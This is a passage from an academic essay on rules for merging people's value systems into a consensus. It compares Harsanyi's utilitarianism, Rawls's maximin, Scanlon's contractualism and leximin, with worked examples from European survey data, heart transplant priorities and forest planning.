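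### From welfare to distance

Even if Harsanyi's arguments succeed for welfare, they support adding up distances only under three conditions. A stakeholder must be worse off the further the consensus lies from their value system. Each additional unit of distance must lower that stakeholder's welfare by the same amount. That amount must also be the same for every stakeholder.

The second condition is easy to overlook, but one could test it by offering a stakeholder a choice between a consensus 0.2 away for certain and a coin toss between a perfect match and a consensus 0.4 away. A stakeholder whose loss is proportional to distance would be indifferent. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the stakeholder would prefer the certain option, and would be indifferent only if it were about 0.28 away.

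The answer changes the utilitarian consensus. Suppose Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being any of the five stakeholders and wants the lowest expected loss:

| Consensus | Expected loss if loss equals distance | Expected loss if loss equals distance squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (median) | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| 0.42 (mean) | 0.192 | 0.062 |
| 0.55 (midpoint) | 0.270 | 0.079 |

If the loss equals the distance, the observer chooses the median, the same consensus as under the sum rule. If it equals the square of the distance, the observer chooses the mean. If it grows with the fourth power of the distance, the observer chooses 0.52 and ranks A above B. Every finite exponent p of 1 or more is therefore utilitarian on some assumption about how people's loss depends on distance, so the name "utilitarian" doesn't belong only to p = 1.

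Greaves's defence of Harsanyi doesn't help here. If welfare has no scale of its own, we can use gambles to define one. But distance already has a scale, which comes from the questionnaire and the formula. Whether that scale matches people's attitudes to risk is an empirical question, and the European value systems described earlier contain no information about gambles.

The third condition brings back the problem of the missing weights. Suppose the stakeholder at 0.9 loses five times as much with each step as the others. The total loss is then lowest at 0.9, not 0.3. The answers look comparable because every priority is recorded between 0 and 1, but a gap of 0.1 may matter more to one person than to another.

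### Averaging the weights in heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, merged people's priorities for allocating donor hearts in the United States. The 26 respondents, all from academic communities, compared pairs of possible results for the whole transplant system. One result might offer more years of life per heart, for example, and the other more transplants for disadvantaged patients. After about 40 comparisons each, an algorithm had estimated how much weight each respondent gave to six objectives. Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the weights:

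| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplants within a year of listing | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Short distance between donor and recipient | 0.04 | 0.04 |

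They describe using the averaged weights as maximising utilitarian social welfare. In their model, a respondent's utility for a result is the sum of its six scores, each multiplied by the respondent's weight for that score. Averaging the 26 respondents' utilities for any result therefore gives the same number as applying the average weights to its scores. This is Harsanyi's formula with the respondents weighted equally, and it produces the mean, not the median that the value aggregation literature calls utilitarian.

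The difference could affect patients. The weight on biologically disadvantaged patients, who are harder to match because of their blood type or antibodies, has a standard deviation larger than its mean. Since weights can't be negative, this suggests a few respondents gave these patients a lot of weight and most gave them little. The median would then be below 0.10, and a policy based on it would do less for these patients.

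The study also contains a reason to expect squared losses. To compare their method with an older one, Zilberstein and colleagues worked out what a person loses if the system pursues somebody else's weights. They assumed a smoothly curved range of possible results, on which more of one objective means less of another, and scaled every set of weights to length 1. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the person's own weights and $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ the weights in use, the loss is

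$$1 - \langle \hat{\mathbf{u}}, \mathbf{u} \rangle = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{u}} - \mathbf{u} \rVert^2$$

A distance of 0.1 produces a loss of 0.005, and a distance of 0.2 produces a loss of 0.02, four times as much. A policy slightly different from a person's ideal is almost as good, and the loss grows as the policies diverge. Adding up these losses favours weights in the same proportions as the mean. But this result depends on the smooth range of policies. If a city can only build a parking lot or a bike lane, a change in the consensus affects nobody until it tips the decision, when the losing side bears its entire loss at once.

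Averaging also requires putting everyone's weights on a common scale, as Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge, and the choice of scale affects the result. Suppose one respondent cares only about survival, and another cares equally about survival and distance. If each person's weights must add up to 1, survival gets 75% of the average. If each person's weight vector must have length 1, as in the formula above, survival gets 71%. The second scale gives more influence to people who spread their concern over several objectives. Neither scale is obviously fairer, and Harsanyi's theorem can't tell us which to use because it doesn't specify how much weight each person should get.

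In simulations based on 2019 transplant records, a policy trained on the averaged weights achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US rules. But the same averaged weights define utility in that comparison, so the result shows that the policy serves the average well and can't show that the average was the right objective.

### Whether a moral view is a kind of welfare

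The respondents in the heart study gave their opinions on what a transplant system should achieve. The "welfare" in the calculation is the degree to which the system satisfies those opinions, whereas Bentham would have added up what happens to the patients. Patients' lives count only as far as the respondents care about them, so if all 26 had given no weight to transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients, a fall in those patients' chances would not in itself have lowered total "welfare".

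Harsanyi distinguished people's own utilities from their moral views. In his scheme, an impartial person forms a moral view by averaging everyone's utilities, and Harsanyi called the result that person's "impersonal preferences". People who reasoned this way from the same facts and the same comparisons of welfare would reach the same moral view, so there would be nothing to merge. Value aggregation combines moral views that people already hold, which the observer argument doesn't cover.

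Treating disagreement as a loss of welfare can also give odd results. In the European data, the judgements on adoption by homosexual couples come from whole populations, and few of the people surveyed belong to such a couple. If distance from the consensus is a harm, a permissive consensus harms a stranger who disapproves of these adoptions, and a restrictive one harms a couple who can't adopt. The formula measures both harms by the gap in scores, so it treats them as equal whenever the gaps are equal. Living under rules one finds wrong is a real burden, but its size depends on how the rules affect a person's life, and two people with identical scores may bear very different burdens.

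Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that aggregated preferences may fail to track value, welfare or what is morally acceptable. They also object that common methods confuse a person's judgement about a particular norm with their all-things-considered preference. They would rather have the people affected agree on standards for each kind of AI system. The legal scholar Matthew Adler also separates the two problems. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016), he asks what is morally better when idealised moral advisers disagree, and treats this as a problem of combining their rankings, using tools that go back to the economist Kenneth Arrow.

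Harsanyi's theorem can still apply if "better for Ann" is read as "better according to Ann's values" rather than as a claim about her welfare. The premises then become conditions on judgements, requiring that each value system ranks gambles coherently, that the consensus does too, and that the consensus ranks one gamble above another whenever all the value systems do. Given these premises, the consensus must evaluate outcomes by a weighted sum of the individual evaluations. If the value of an outcome is the sum of its scores, as in the heart study, this means averaging the scores.

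The sum rule can break the last of those conditions. Suppose three residents each give a different project (the library, the park or the bus lane) a score of 1 and the other two -0.1. Each resident's scores add up to 0.8, so they all want the city to build all three. The sum rule takes the median score for each project, which is -0.1, so the package scores -0.3 and is rejected even though every resident wants it. Taking the mean instead gives each project about 0.27 and the package 0.8.

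On this reading, Harsanyi's theorem counts against the rule that the literature calls utilitarian and in favour of the mean. The weights in the average now represent how much influence each person's judgement has on the consensus, instead of comparing how much people gain or lose. Equal weights then need to be defended as a fair division of influence, and neither of Harsanyi's arguments does this.

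## The case for the worst-off: Rawls and the strongest complaint

Utilitarians let many small gains outweigh one person's large loss. Rawls (1971) objected in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It makes sense for one person to accept an hour of pain at the dentist in return for years of healthy teeth, because the same person has both the pain and the benefit. Rawls thought utilitarians wrongly extend this reasoning to a whole society, where the losers and the gainers are different people.

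This is an objection to summing, but it doesn't show what should replace the sum, so a rule that favours the worst-off needs its own argument. The literature on value aggregation calls its worst-off rule "Rawlsian", but Rawls's argument for favouring the worst-off was about something quite different from distance.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls asks which principles people would agree to live by if they didn't know who they would be. In this "original position", a veil of ignorance keeps people from knowing their class, their talents, their idea of a good life or whether they enjoy taking risks, but they still know general facts about economics and psychology. Nobody can tailor the principles to their own situation, so Rawls considers whatever they agree on to be fair. Harsanyi's impartial observer is behind a similar veil.

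Rawls argues that people in the original position would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as the vote, free speech, freedom of conscience and protection from arbitrary arrest. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all and the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last requirement is the difference principle. The first principle takes precedence, so no economic gain can make up for a loss of basic liberty.

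The difference principle often permits inequality. Suppose a society can choose between three tax systems. Under the first, the richer and poorer halves both earn 10. Under the second, which leaves people more reason to train and work, the richer half earns 24 and the poorer half earns 16. Under the third, they earn 32 and 14. The difference principle selects the second system, where the poorer half earns most. Someone maximising average income would select the third.

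The principle covers the distribution of what Rawls calls primary goods, things people want whatever else they want, such as income, wealth, powers and opportunities. It compares the prospects that go with social positions, not the fortunes of particular individuals. It applies to the basic structure of a society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social institutions.

Rawls warns that his principles may not work for private associations or smaller groups, and that relations between states may require different ones. His principles also do not cover a person deciding how to divide goods among needy people they know. Even within a single legal system, scholars dispute how far the difference principle reaches. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana, on Rawlsian Contractualism*, applies it to much of property and contract law but not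 to all of tort law, while Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana apply it there too.

So Rawls's principle doesn't apply to the four friends choosing a car or to the 34 countries in the European data. It probably doesn't apply to a city's participatory budget either.

### When caution is reasonable

The argument for the difference principle relies on a decision rule called maximin, which compares options by their worst possible outcomes and picks the one whose worst outcome is best. Rawls illustrates it with three decisions whose results, in dollars, depend on circumstances the chooser can't control:

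| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | -700 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Second | -800 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Third | 500 | 600 | 800 |

Maximin selects the third decision, which can't bring in less than $500. Rawls doesn't recommend the rule for general use. He thinks it becomes reasonable as a situation comes closer to meeting three conditions:

1. The chooser has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
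2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes the chooser could hardly accept.

In his view the original position meets all three. The veil hides the information people would need to estimate their chances. The two principles guarantee equal liberty and a decent share of primary goods, and people have little reason to risk these for more. A utilitarian society might instead restrict some people's liberties to benefit everyone else.

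Rawls adds that people in the original position are making a final agreement rather than placing a bet, so they must be able to keep it however things turn out. Someone who gambled on utilitarianism and ended up with poor prospects for life, because others gained more, might find the agreement impossible to honour. Rawls calls this problem the strains of commitment. The better-off might also feel some strain under the difference principle, but they would be giving up extra income, not a basic liberty.

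### Harsanyi's attack and the replies

Harsanyi published a version of the original position four years before Rawls first published his, and he thought Rawls had combined a good idea with a bad decision rule. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which would require a flight with a small risk of crashing. Maximin requires taking the dull job, however small that risk, and by the same reasoning it would forbid anyone from ever crossing a street.

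Rawls can reply that this case fails his second condition, since the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job. But Harsanyi also argues that maximin gives sensible advice only where maximising expected utility would give much the same advice. Rawls's own table supports this. If the three circumstances are equally likely, the third decision also has the highest average, $633 against $433 for each of the others.

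Harsanyi's best-known example is a doctor's moral choice between two patients with pneumonia when there is only enough antibiotic for one. With the drug, the otherwise healthy patient would recover fully, while the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Harsanyi says that by the difference principle the doctor should treat the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, whereas by utilitarianism and common sense the doctor should treat the patient who would recover.

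In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls answered that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't tell doctors how to treat patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He argued that a whole country also has to decide whether to give scarce medical resources to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and asked how many people it takes for moral principles to change.

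Harsanyi is right that the number of people affected can't make the difference, but Rawls distinguishes institutions that shape people's entire lives from particular handouts. The example also fits Rawls's theory badly because he classes health as a natural good, which society doesn't distribute directly. He identifies the least advantaged by their social primary goods, so a millionaire with cancer wouldn't be among them. The example does count against any rule that gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off overall.

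Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about the equal chances that Harsanyi gives his observer. Rawls accepts that equal chances are reasonable if people use probabilities at all, but he thinks a decision this important shouldn't rest on probabilities that come from having no information. Harsanyi again replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. When someone chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, their choice shows which result they consider at least as likely as the other. He argues that someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were practically certain.

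In the previous section, Harsanyi's observer preferred utilities of 9, 6 and 0 for three people to 4 for everybody. Someone maximizing expected utility would prefer the second arrangement only if they put their chance of being the worst-off above about 47%, instead of one in three, with the other two positions equally likely. Maximin selects the second arrangement whatever the chances are, because its lowest utility is 4 rather than 0.

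In later work Rawls relied less on the missing probabilities and more on the other two conditions. This strengthens the case for equal liberty but weakens the case for the difference principle. Suppose a society secures everyone's liberties and a decent minimum income, and above that maximises the average. Nobody there can face an intolerable outcome, so the third condition no longer supports maximin.

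Rawls regarded this mixed principle as the strongest rival to his own. His final argument against it was that the better-off shouldn't gain at the expense of the worse-off. Otsuka's draft paper *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025) finds a flaw in this argument. In the tax example, both halves of the population do better under the second and third systems than under equality. Rawls arrives at the second by starting from equality and moving in small steps until a further step would hurt the poorer half. But we don't have to take that route. Everyone also gains if we move directly from equality to the third system, and moving from there to the second would benefit the poorer half at the expense of the richer. Otsuka still defends the difference principle, but on more personal grounds, by comparing how each individual fares with how that same individual could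 have fared.

Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about what the veil of ignorance should model, not about a technical point in decision theory. Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy and reciprocity between people, whereas Harsanyi includes them to model an impersonal point of view. This seems right, because whether people behind the veil may calculate their chances depends on what the veil is for, which mathematics can't determine.

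### Distance is not disadvantage

Researchers on value aggregation apply Rawls's name to rules he might not have accepted as his. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, call the rule that maximises the benefit to the least well-off group "Rawlsian". Gibson is more careful in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, describing a similar rule as only loosely inspired by Rawls. Both rules concern how well people do, whereas the worst-off rule for merging value systems does not. It counts the rich resident with very unusual opinions as worst-off, even though that resident lacks none of Rawls's primary goods.

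People find very different things worthwhile, so Rawls thought it "pointless" to look for a measure that compares them across all their final ends. He compared them instead by primary goods, such as income and liberty, which everyone has a use for. Measuring how badly off people are by their distance from the consensus brings the problem back, because a stakeholder who is 0.35 away on religion and one who is 0.35 away on thrift count as equally badly off.

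The conditions that made maximin reasonable don't carry over well either. Anyone who merges value systems has the stakeholders' grades, so the probabilities are available. In the running example, one in five stakeholders is at 0.9. The worst-off rule guarantees every stakeholder a distance of at most 0.35, but no one can say whether that is a satisfactory minimum. A distance of 0.60 might be intolerable if the consensus decided who could practise their religion, but hardly if it divided money between parks and libraries. Rawls protects religious freedom through his first principle, before the difference principle applies. The strains of commitment are also weaker where a city can revise its consensus every year.

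The shift from primary goods to distances also exposes the rule to an objection that Rawls could set aside. Under the difference principle, the justice of giving the rich another billion dollars might depend on whether the poorest gained or lost a penny. Rawls answered that such cases don't arise in real economies, where people's prospects are tied together and benefits can't be moved freely from one person to another. A single consensus grade does allow such transfers, because moving it 0.01 closer to one extreme moves it 0.01 further from the other. If 999 people give a priority a grade of 0.3 and one person gives it 0.9, the worst-off rule sets the consensus at 0.6. Compared with a consensus of 0.3, this brings one person 0.3 closer but moves the other 999 from a perfect match to a distance of 0.3.

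### The strongest complaint

Rawls argued that a cautious choice in the original position would be easier to justify to the chooser's descendants. Harsanyi countered that every descendant except the worst-off would have a "legitimate complaint" against an ancestor who had given the worst-off undue priority. T. M. Scanlon developed a theory that judges principles mainly by complaints of this kind, and it supports the worst-off rule better than the original position does.

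Scanlon set out his contractualist theory in "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Its central idea is that people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Philosophers often explain this in terms of complaints. Each person may object to a principle because of what it would do to them, and a principle stands if every alternative would face a complaint at least as strong as the strongest one against it. Complaints are compared individually, so weak complaints from many people don't add up to a strong one.

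Like Scanlon's theory, the worst-off rule ignores how many people have a complaint. Scanlon's theory also doesn't need a veil of ignorance or probabilities. If a person's distance from the consensus measures the strength of their complaint, the rule picks the consensus that minimizes the strongest complaint.

Whether distance measures the strength of a complaint depends on what people compare their situation with. Suppose a complaint is as strong as the difference between how someone fares and how they could have fared. Any stakeholder's own value system could have been chosen as the consensus, and their distance from it would then have been zero. Each person's shortfall therefore equals their distance from the actual consensus, and the worst-off rule follows.

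But Scanlon doesn't let people compare their situation only with their own ideal. What a person would gain from an alternative has to be weighed against what others would lose from it. He says that attention goes first to those who would do worst under a principle, but that the principle best for them need not win. For the five stakeholders, the choice between the median and the midpoint looks like this:

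| Stakeholder's grade | Distance from 0.30 | Distance from 0.55 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | +0.25 |
| 0.3 (two stakeholders) | 0.00 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.35 | -0.25 |

The stakeholder at 0.9 can complain that a consensus of 0.30 is 0.25 further from their position than 0.55 is, and the stakeholder at 0.2 can make an equally strong complaint about 0.55 compared with 0.30. This happens with any two candidates between the extremes, because moving the consensus toward one of these stakeholders moves it the same distance away from the other. Measured this way, the strongest complaint doesn't even rule out a consensus of 0.9.

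The tie breaks if harm grows faster than distance. If harm is the square of distance, moving the consensus from 0.30 to 0.55 would reduce the harm to the stakeholder at 0.9 by 0.24 and increase the harm to the stakeholder at 0.2 by only 0.11, so the complaint against 0.30 is stronger. The midpoint, 0.55, is the only consensus that survives every such comparison. Scanlon's test can therefore support the worst-off rule, provided each further unit of distance hurts more than the last and the same distance hurts everybody equally. As with the sum rule, the grades alone can't confirm these assumptions. Under the same assumption of squared losses, Harsanyi's observer chose the mean.

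A complaint also needs a reason behind it. If a town gives equal access a middling priority, a wheelchair user can object that they can't get into the library. A thrifty neighbour who is just as far from the consensus, on the other side, can object to a slightly higher tax bill. The wheelchair user's complaint still seems stronger.

Only individuals have complaints in Scanlon's theory, which raises a further difficulty when the stakeholders are countries. Moving the European consensus towards Georgia's 0.94 for religiosity does nothing for the 6% of Georgians who don't consider religion important. It also doesn't account for devout people in the Czech Republic, who may be further from their country's grade than Georgia is from the consensus.

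### The extreme stakeholder

Some people have no valid complaint, however far they are from the consensus. Rawls argues that someone who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has "no claim whatever to this enjoyment", because it depends on violating a principle that person would have accepted in the original position.

The worst-off rule for value systems contains no such restriction. Suppose 99 residents score the harassment of a religious minority at -1 and one fanatic scores it at 1. The median is -1 and the mean is -0.98. The worst-off rule gives 0, meaning that harassment neither promotes nor demotes the value. The members of the minority, who have the most to lose, are among the 99, but their scores count no more than those of the other residents who chose -1. The difference principle would give the fanatic no special treatment, because cruel opinions don't reduce a person's income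 or liberties.

Moore and colleagues instead criticise the sum for "fanaticism", because it can favour small groups with strong opinions. They add up benefits, and one group's benefit can be large enough to outweigh everyone else's. But minimising the sum of distances gives the median, which fanatics affect less than the mean or the midpoint.

One reply is to admit only reasonable value systems to the merger. Gabriel asks whether AI systems should learn from everyone's behaviour or leave out people who are "manifestly unethical" or "unreasonable". Leaving out the fanatic restores the score of -1, but it gives whoever decides on exclusions a lot of power. If they exclude the fifth stakeholder in the running example, the midpoint falls from 0.55 to 0.30 and the ranking of the two values flips. The median stays at 0.30 either way. A majority could therefore restore its consensus by declaring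 the outlier unreasonable, even though the midpoint was supposed to protect outliers. Excluding people for their moral views also requires a moral standard from outside the merger, which was meant to avoid imposing one.

Rawls's own approach suggests protecting rights first. A city could fix the score for harassment at -1 and merge only the judgements that don't affect anyone's basic liberties. This is the most convincing reply for clear cases, and it leaves everyone with some say over the rest. The score has to be fixed, not just limited, because if the city only required a score of -0.5 or lower, the worst-off rule would choose -0.5, the allowed score closest to the fanatic's.

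The difficulty arises where people disagree about what the rights are. In the European data, Azerbaijan and Iceland are furthest apart on adoption by homosexual couples. Azerbaijan's disapproval should have no influence on that score if equal treatment in adoption is a right. Otherwise it counts in full, and this rule gives it more weight than almost anything else. The merger can't determine whether equal treatment in adoption is a right. Harsanyi also objected to giving liberties absolute priority, since a poor country might reasonably accept a small restriction for a large economic gain. Rawls allowed exceptions only where social conditions prevent people from exercising the liberties effectively and the restriction helps to change those conditions.

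Capping the distances, so that nobody counts as further away than some maximum, either changes nothing under the worst-off rule or leaves the rule unable to choose. With a cap of 0.40, the consensus of the five stakeholders stays at 0.55, where nobody reaches the cap. With a cap of 0.30, every possible consensus has the same largest distance, because at least one stakeholder is always 0.35 or further away.

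A cap does work at p = 2. With the cap at 0.30, the consensus becomes 0.30, the mean of the four stakeholders who agree most closely, and the fifth has no influence. But the cap depends only on how far away somebody is, so a resident who can't use the stairs would lose influence just as a fanatic would.

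## Leximin and the axioms that separate it from a sum

The worst-off rule compares candidates for the consensus only by their largest distance. It ranks two candidates equally if they have the same largest distance, even when one of them is better for every stakeholder except the worst-off.

Suppose two stakeholders merge their grades for two priorities, with grades of 0 and 1 on the first and 0.4 and 0.5 on the second. The consensus on the first has to be 0.5, since any other grade would be more than 0.5 away from one of them. The consensus on the second can then be anything from 0 to 0.9 without creating a larger gap. A grade of 0.9 is 0.5 away from one stakeholder and 0.4 from the other, while 0.45 is only 0.05 away from both. Both stakeholders would prefer 0.45, but the two grades are equally good under the worst-off rule.

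Ties of this kind explain why the European merger had two equally optimal scores for divorce. They can also make the worst-off rule look more expensive than it is. The Swedish forestry case mentioned earlier is an example. Its data come from a planning exercise in the town of Lycksele, which Nordström, Romero and colleagues describe in *Aggregation of preferences in participatory forest planning with multiple criteria*. From these data, Salas-Molina and colleagues got the following results:

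| Rule | Largest gap | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 6.00 | 1.05 |
| p = infinity | 4.00 | 3.03 |
| Balanced mix of p = 1 and p = infinity | 4.00 | 1.13 |

The consensuses in the second and third rows both have a largest gap of 4.00, so the worst-off rule ranks them equally. The software happened to return the one in the second row, whose mean gap is almost three times that of the first row. The third row shows that the largest gap can fall from 6.00 to 4.00 while the mean rises only from 1.05 to 1.13, or about 8%. Salas-Molina and colleagues present the third row as a balance between two ethical principles, but compared with the second row, the mix only breaks a tie in favour of the lower mean.

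### Breaking ties without a total

Leximin is another way to break ties. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same:

1. For each candidate, list the stakeholders' distances from largest to smallest.
2. Compare the largest distances. The candidate with the smaller one wins.
3. If they are equal, compare the second-largest distances, then the third-largest, until two of them differ.
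4. If the lists are identical, the candidates are equally good.

Suppose one candidate leaves three stakeholders at distances of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and another leaves them at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.30. The largest distances are equal, so leximin compares the second largest and selects the second candidate, because 0.30 is less than 0.40. Breaking the tie by total distance would select the first, because 1.00 is less than 1.10. The person at 0.50 need not be the same in both cases, because leximin compares positions in the sorted list, not individuals.

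Amartya Sen defined leximin in 1970 in connection with Rawls's work. Its full name was the lexicographic maximin rule, which Sen shortened to leximin in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976).

Leximin's result depends on what goes into the list. If the list contains every gap on every entry, leximin gives the midpoint of the extreme grades on each entry, which is 0.5 and 0.45 for the two stakeholders above. If the list contains one total per person, some ties remain. For example, a consensus of 0.55 and 0.40 leaves each stakeholder with a total distance of 0.55, and so does a consensus of 0.45 and 0.50. Leximin doesn't break this tie, although the two consensuses rank the values in the first comparison in opposite orders.

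### What the sum and leximin share

In the 1970s, economists worked out which conditions lead to a sum and which lead to leximin. Their theorems are about welfare, where a higher number is better, but they carry over to distances if a smaller distance counts as higher welfare. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, derived both rules from a common core of three conditions:

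- **Independence.** The ranking of two options depends only on how well off people are under those two options, and not on any third option.
- **Strong Pareto.** This is the Pareto condition from Harsanyi's theorem, without the gambles.
- **Anonymity.** It doesn't matter which person has which level of welfare.

The rule must also produce a consistent ranking for every possible combination of welfare levels.

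What separates the two rules in this approach is which comparisons between people make sense. Suppose option X gives two people welfare of 4 and 5, and option Y gives them 1 and 9. The table shows what happens when the same situation is written in different numbers:

| Numbers used | Option X | Option Y | Sum selects | Leximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 5 | 1, 9 | Y | X |
| Square root of every number | 2, 2.24 | 1, 3 | X | X |
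| 10 added to the first person's numbers | 14, 5 | 11, 9 | Y | Y |

If we can tell only who is better off than whom, the first two rows contain the same information, because taking square roots keeps all the numbers in order. The sum gives different answers for these two rows, so it relies on information we don't have. If we can compare only gains and losses, the first and third rows contain the same information, because adding 10 to one person's numbers leaves that person's gains and losses unchanged. In this case, leximin gives different answers for rows with the same information.

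D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that when only gains and losses are comparable, the sum is the only rule that satisfies the three shared conditions. This result leads to utilitarianism without Harsanyi's gambles. When only levels are comparable, they needed two more conditions to get leximin. One is separability, which means that people who are equally well off under both options don't affect the choice between them. The other rules out leximax, which gives priority to the best-off instead of the worst-off. The sum also satisfies these two conditions, so the theorems differ only in the comparisons they allow.

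### Hammond equity

The economist Peter Hammond had already characterised leximin in 1976, using a moral condition where d'Aspremont and Gevers would later use an informational one. According to Bosmans and Ooghe's summary, his theorem shows that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and a condition now called Hammond equity.

Hammond equity applies when two people want different options, everyone else is equally well off under both, and one of the two is worse off than the other whichever option is chosen. The option that the worse-off person prefers is then at least as good. Here are two changes that it approves:

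| | Distance of further stakeholder | Distance of nearer stakeholder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| First change | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Second change | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.09 |

In the first change, the further stakeholder gains exactly as much as the nearer one loses. Many people who care about equality would approve, and the sum rule ranks the two outcomes equally. In the second, the nearer stakeholder loses 0.40 and the further one gains only 0.01. Both changes are acceptable under Hammond equity, because the sizes of the gain and loss don't matter as long as the nearer stakeholder stays nearer.

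The sum's counterpart to Hammond equity is "incremental equity", under which taking an amount of welfare from one person and giving the same amount to another never makes things better or worse, however well off the two people are. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2001), in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*, report a theorem in which this axiom and strong Pareto together lead to the sum. Neither this theorem nor Hammond's needs a restriction on which comparisons are possible. Each relies on an axiom about how one person's loss weighs against another's gain. Under Hammond equity, no loss to the better-off person is large enough to cancel a gain to the worse-off one, unless it would reverse their positions.

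Applying a condition on two people repeatedly can settle choices that affect many. Suppose one stakeholder is at a distance of 0.60 and a thousand others are at 0.10. The first stakeholder then moves 0.00001 closer, and one of the others moves out to 0.50. Under Hammond equity, the result is at least as good as before, since nobody else is affected. Repeating this with each of the remaining 999 leaves one person 0.01 closer and a thousand people each 0.40 further away. Every step is at least as good as the one before it, so the final result is at least as good as the starting point. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved in general that a rule that is equitable in this sense between two people must be equitable in the same sense in every choice, provided that it satisfies independence and can handle any combination of welfare levels.

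That proviso matters for merging value systems. With the five stakeholders in the running example, no shift in the consensus changes only two people's distances, so none of the steps in the chain is possible. Hammond equity therefore does not directly apply to that merger. It constrains the choice of rule because one rule must rank every conceivable set of distances, including sets that no actual group will produce.

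### What distances tell us

Distances on a shared scale allow comparisons of both levels and gains, so the available information doesn't determine which rule to use when merging value systems. For example, a stakeholder at 0.60 is further away than one at 0.10, and a move from 0.10 to 0.50 is forty times as large as a move from 0.60 to 0.59. D'Aspremont and Gevers considered the argument for leximin that it requires less information, but they thought this advantage was illusory once any comparisons between people were allowed. They ended their 1977 paper by asking which other rules satisfy their conditions when both levels and gains are comparable.

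*Leximin and utilitarian rules* (Gevers and Deschamps, 1978) shows that with three or more people, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability leave only leximin, leximax and the sum, although the theorem doesn't determine how to rank options with equal totals. Hardly anybody defends leximax. So when all the information is available, the choice between leximin and the sum has to rest on something other than these axioms.

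The theorem excludes the intermediate exponents because it requires that adding the same amount to everyone's number never changes the ranking. The exponent p = 2 violates this requirement. Distances of 0.44 and 0.44 have a smaller sum of squares than distances of 0.60 and 0.20 (0.387 against 0.400), but adding 0.1 to all four distances reverses the order (0.583 against 0.580). The requirement is reasonable for welfare, because nobody knows where zero welfare is, but not for distances, where zero means that the stakeholder's value system and the consensus coincide. When the zero is fixed and only the unit of measurement is arbitrary, sums of powers are also admissible, as the 2001 survey by d'Aspremont and Gevers shows, so the axioms don't force a choice between the two ends of the scale.

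The case for leximin then depends on whether Hammond equity is right. Sen found it appealing for two people, but much more so when nobody can compare the size of their gains and losses. If all we know is that one person is worse off either way, siding with that person is sensible. With distances, we also know that the worse-off person gains 0.01 while the other loses 0.40, and someone who still approves has to think that the size of the loss doesn't matter.

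A defender of leximin might answer that the figures of 0.01 and 0.40 are less trustworthy than they look. D'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, repeats an example by Luce and Raiffa that supports this doubt. Two voters disagree about which of two candidates should win. To measure how strongly they feel, someone asks them to rank 98 other candidates. One voter places all 98 between the two real candidates. The other cares about a single issue and sorts everybody into "for" and "against". Counting the steps between the two real candidates makes the first voter's preference seem 99 times as strong, but the count only shows that this voter draws finer distinctions.

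The same thing can happen in a questionnaire about values. A respondent who marks every answer 0 or 1 will tend to be further from the consensus than one with equally firm convictions who stays between 0.3 and 0.7. This makes the levels as doubtful as the differences, since it affects who counts as furthest away. People can often agree on who is worse off in income even if they can't agree on by how much. But who is further from the consensus and by how much are both calculated from the same questionnaire, so distrust of the scale is no reason to prefer leximin to a sum.

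### Tiny gains and small errors

Leximin faces the standard objection to the worst-off rule, that a tiny gain to one person can outweigh large losses to many. Sen asked whether it makes sense for one person's interests to prevail over the opposing interests of everyone else in a community of a billion. He thought the move from two people to many was the weakest part of the case for leximin. He also pointed out that this objection doesn't justify using the sum, which can still favor the better-off person in a conflict between two.

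The economist Bertil Tungodden tested whether leximin could be softened by giving priority only to people who are badly off, defined as having welfare below some fraction of the mean. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, he found that this restricted priority, combined with strong Pareto and anonymity, implies priority for the worse off at every level of welfare, so the result is leximin again. The proof fails if the threshold is a percentile, such as the median, instead of a fraction of the mean.

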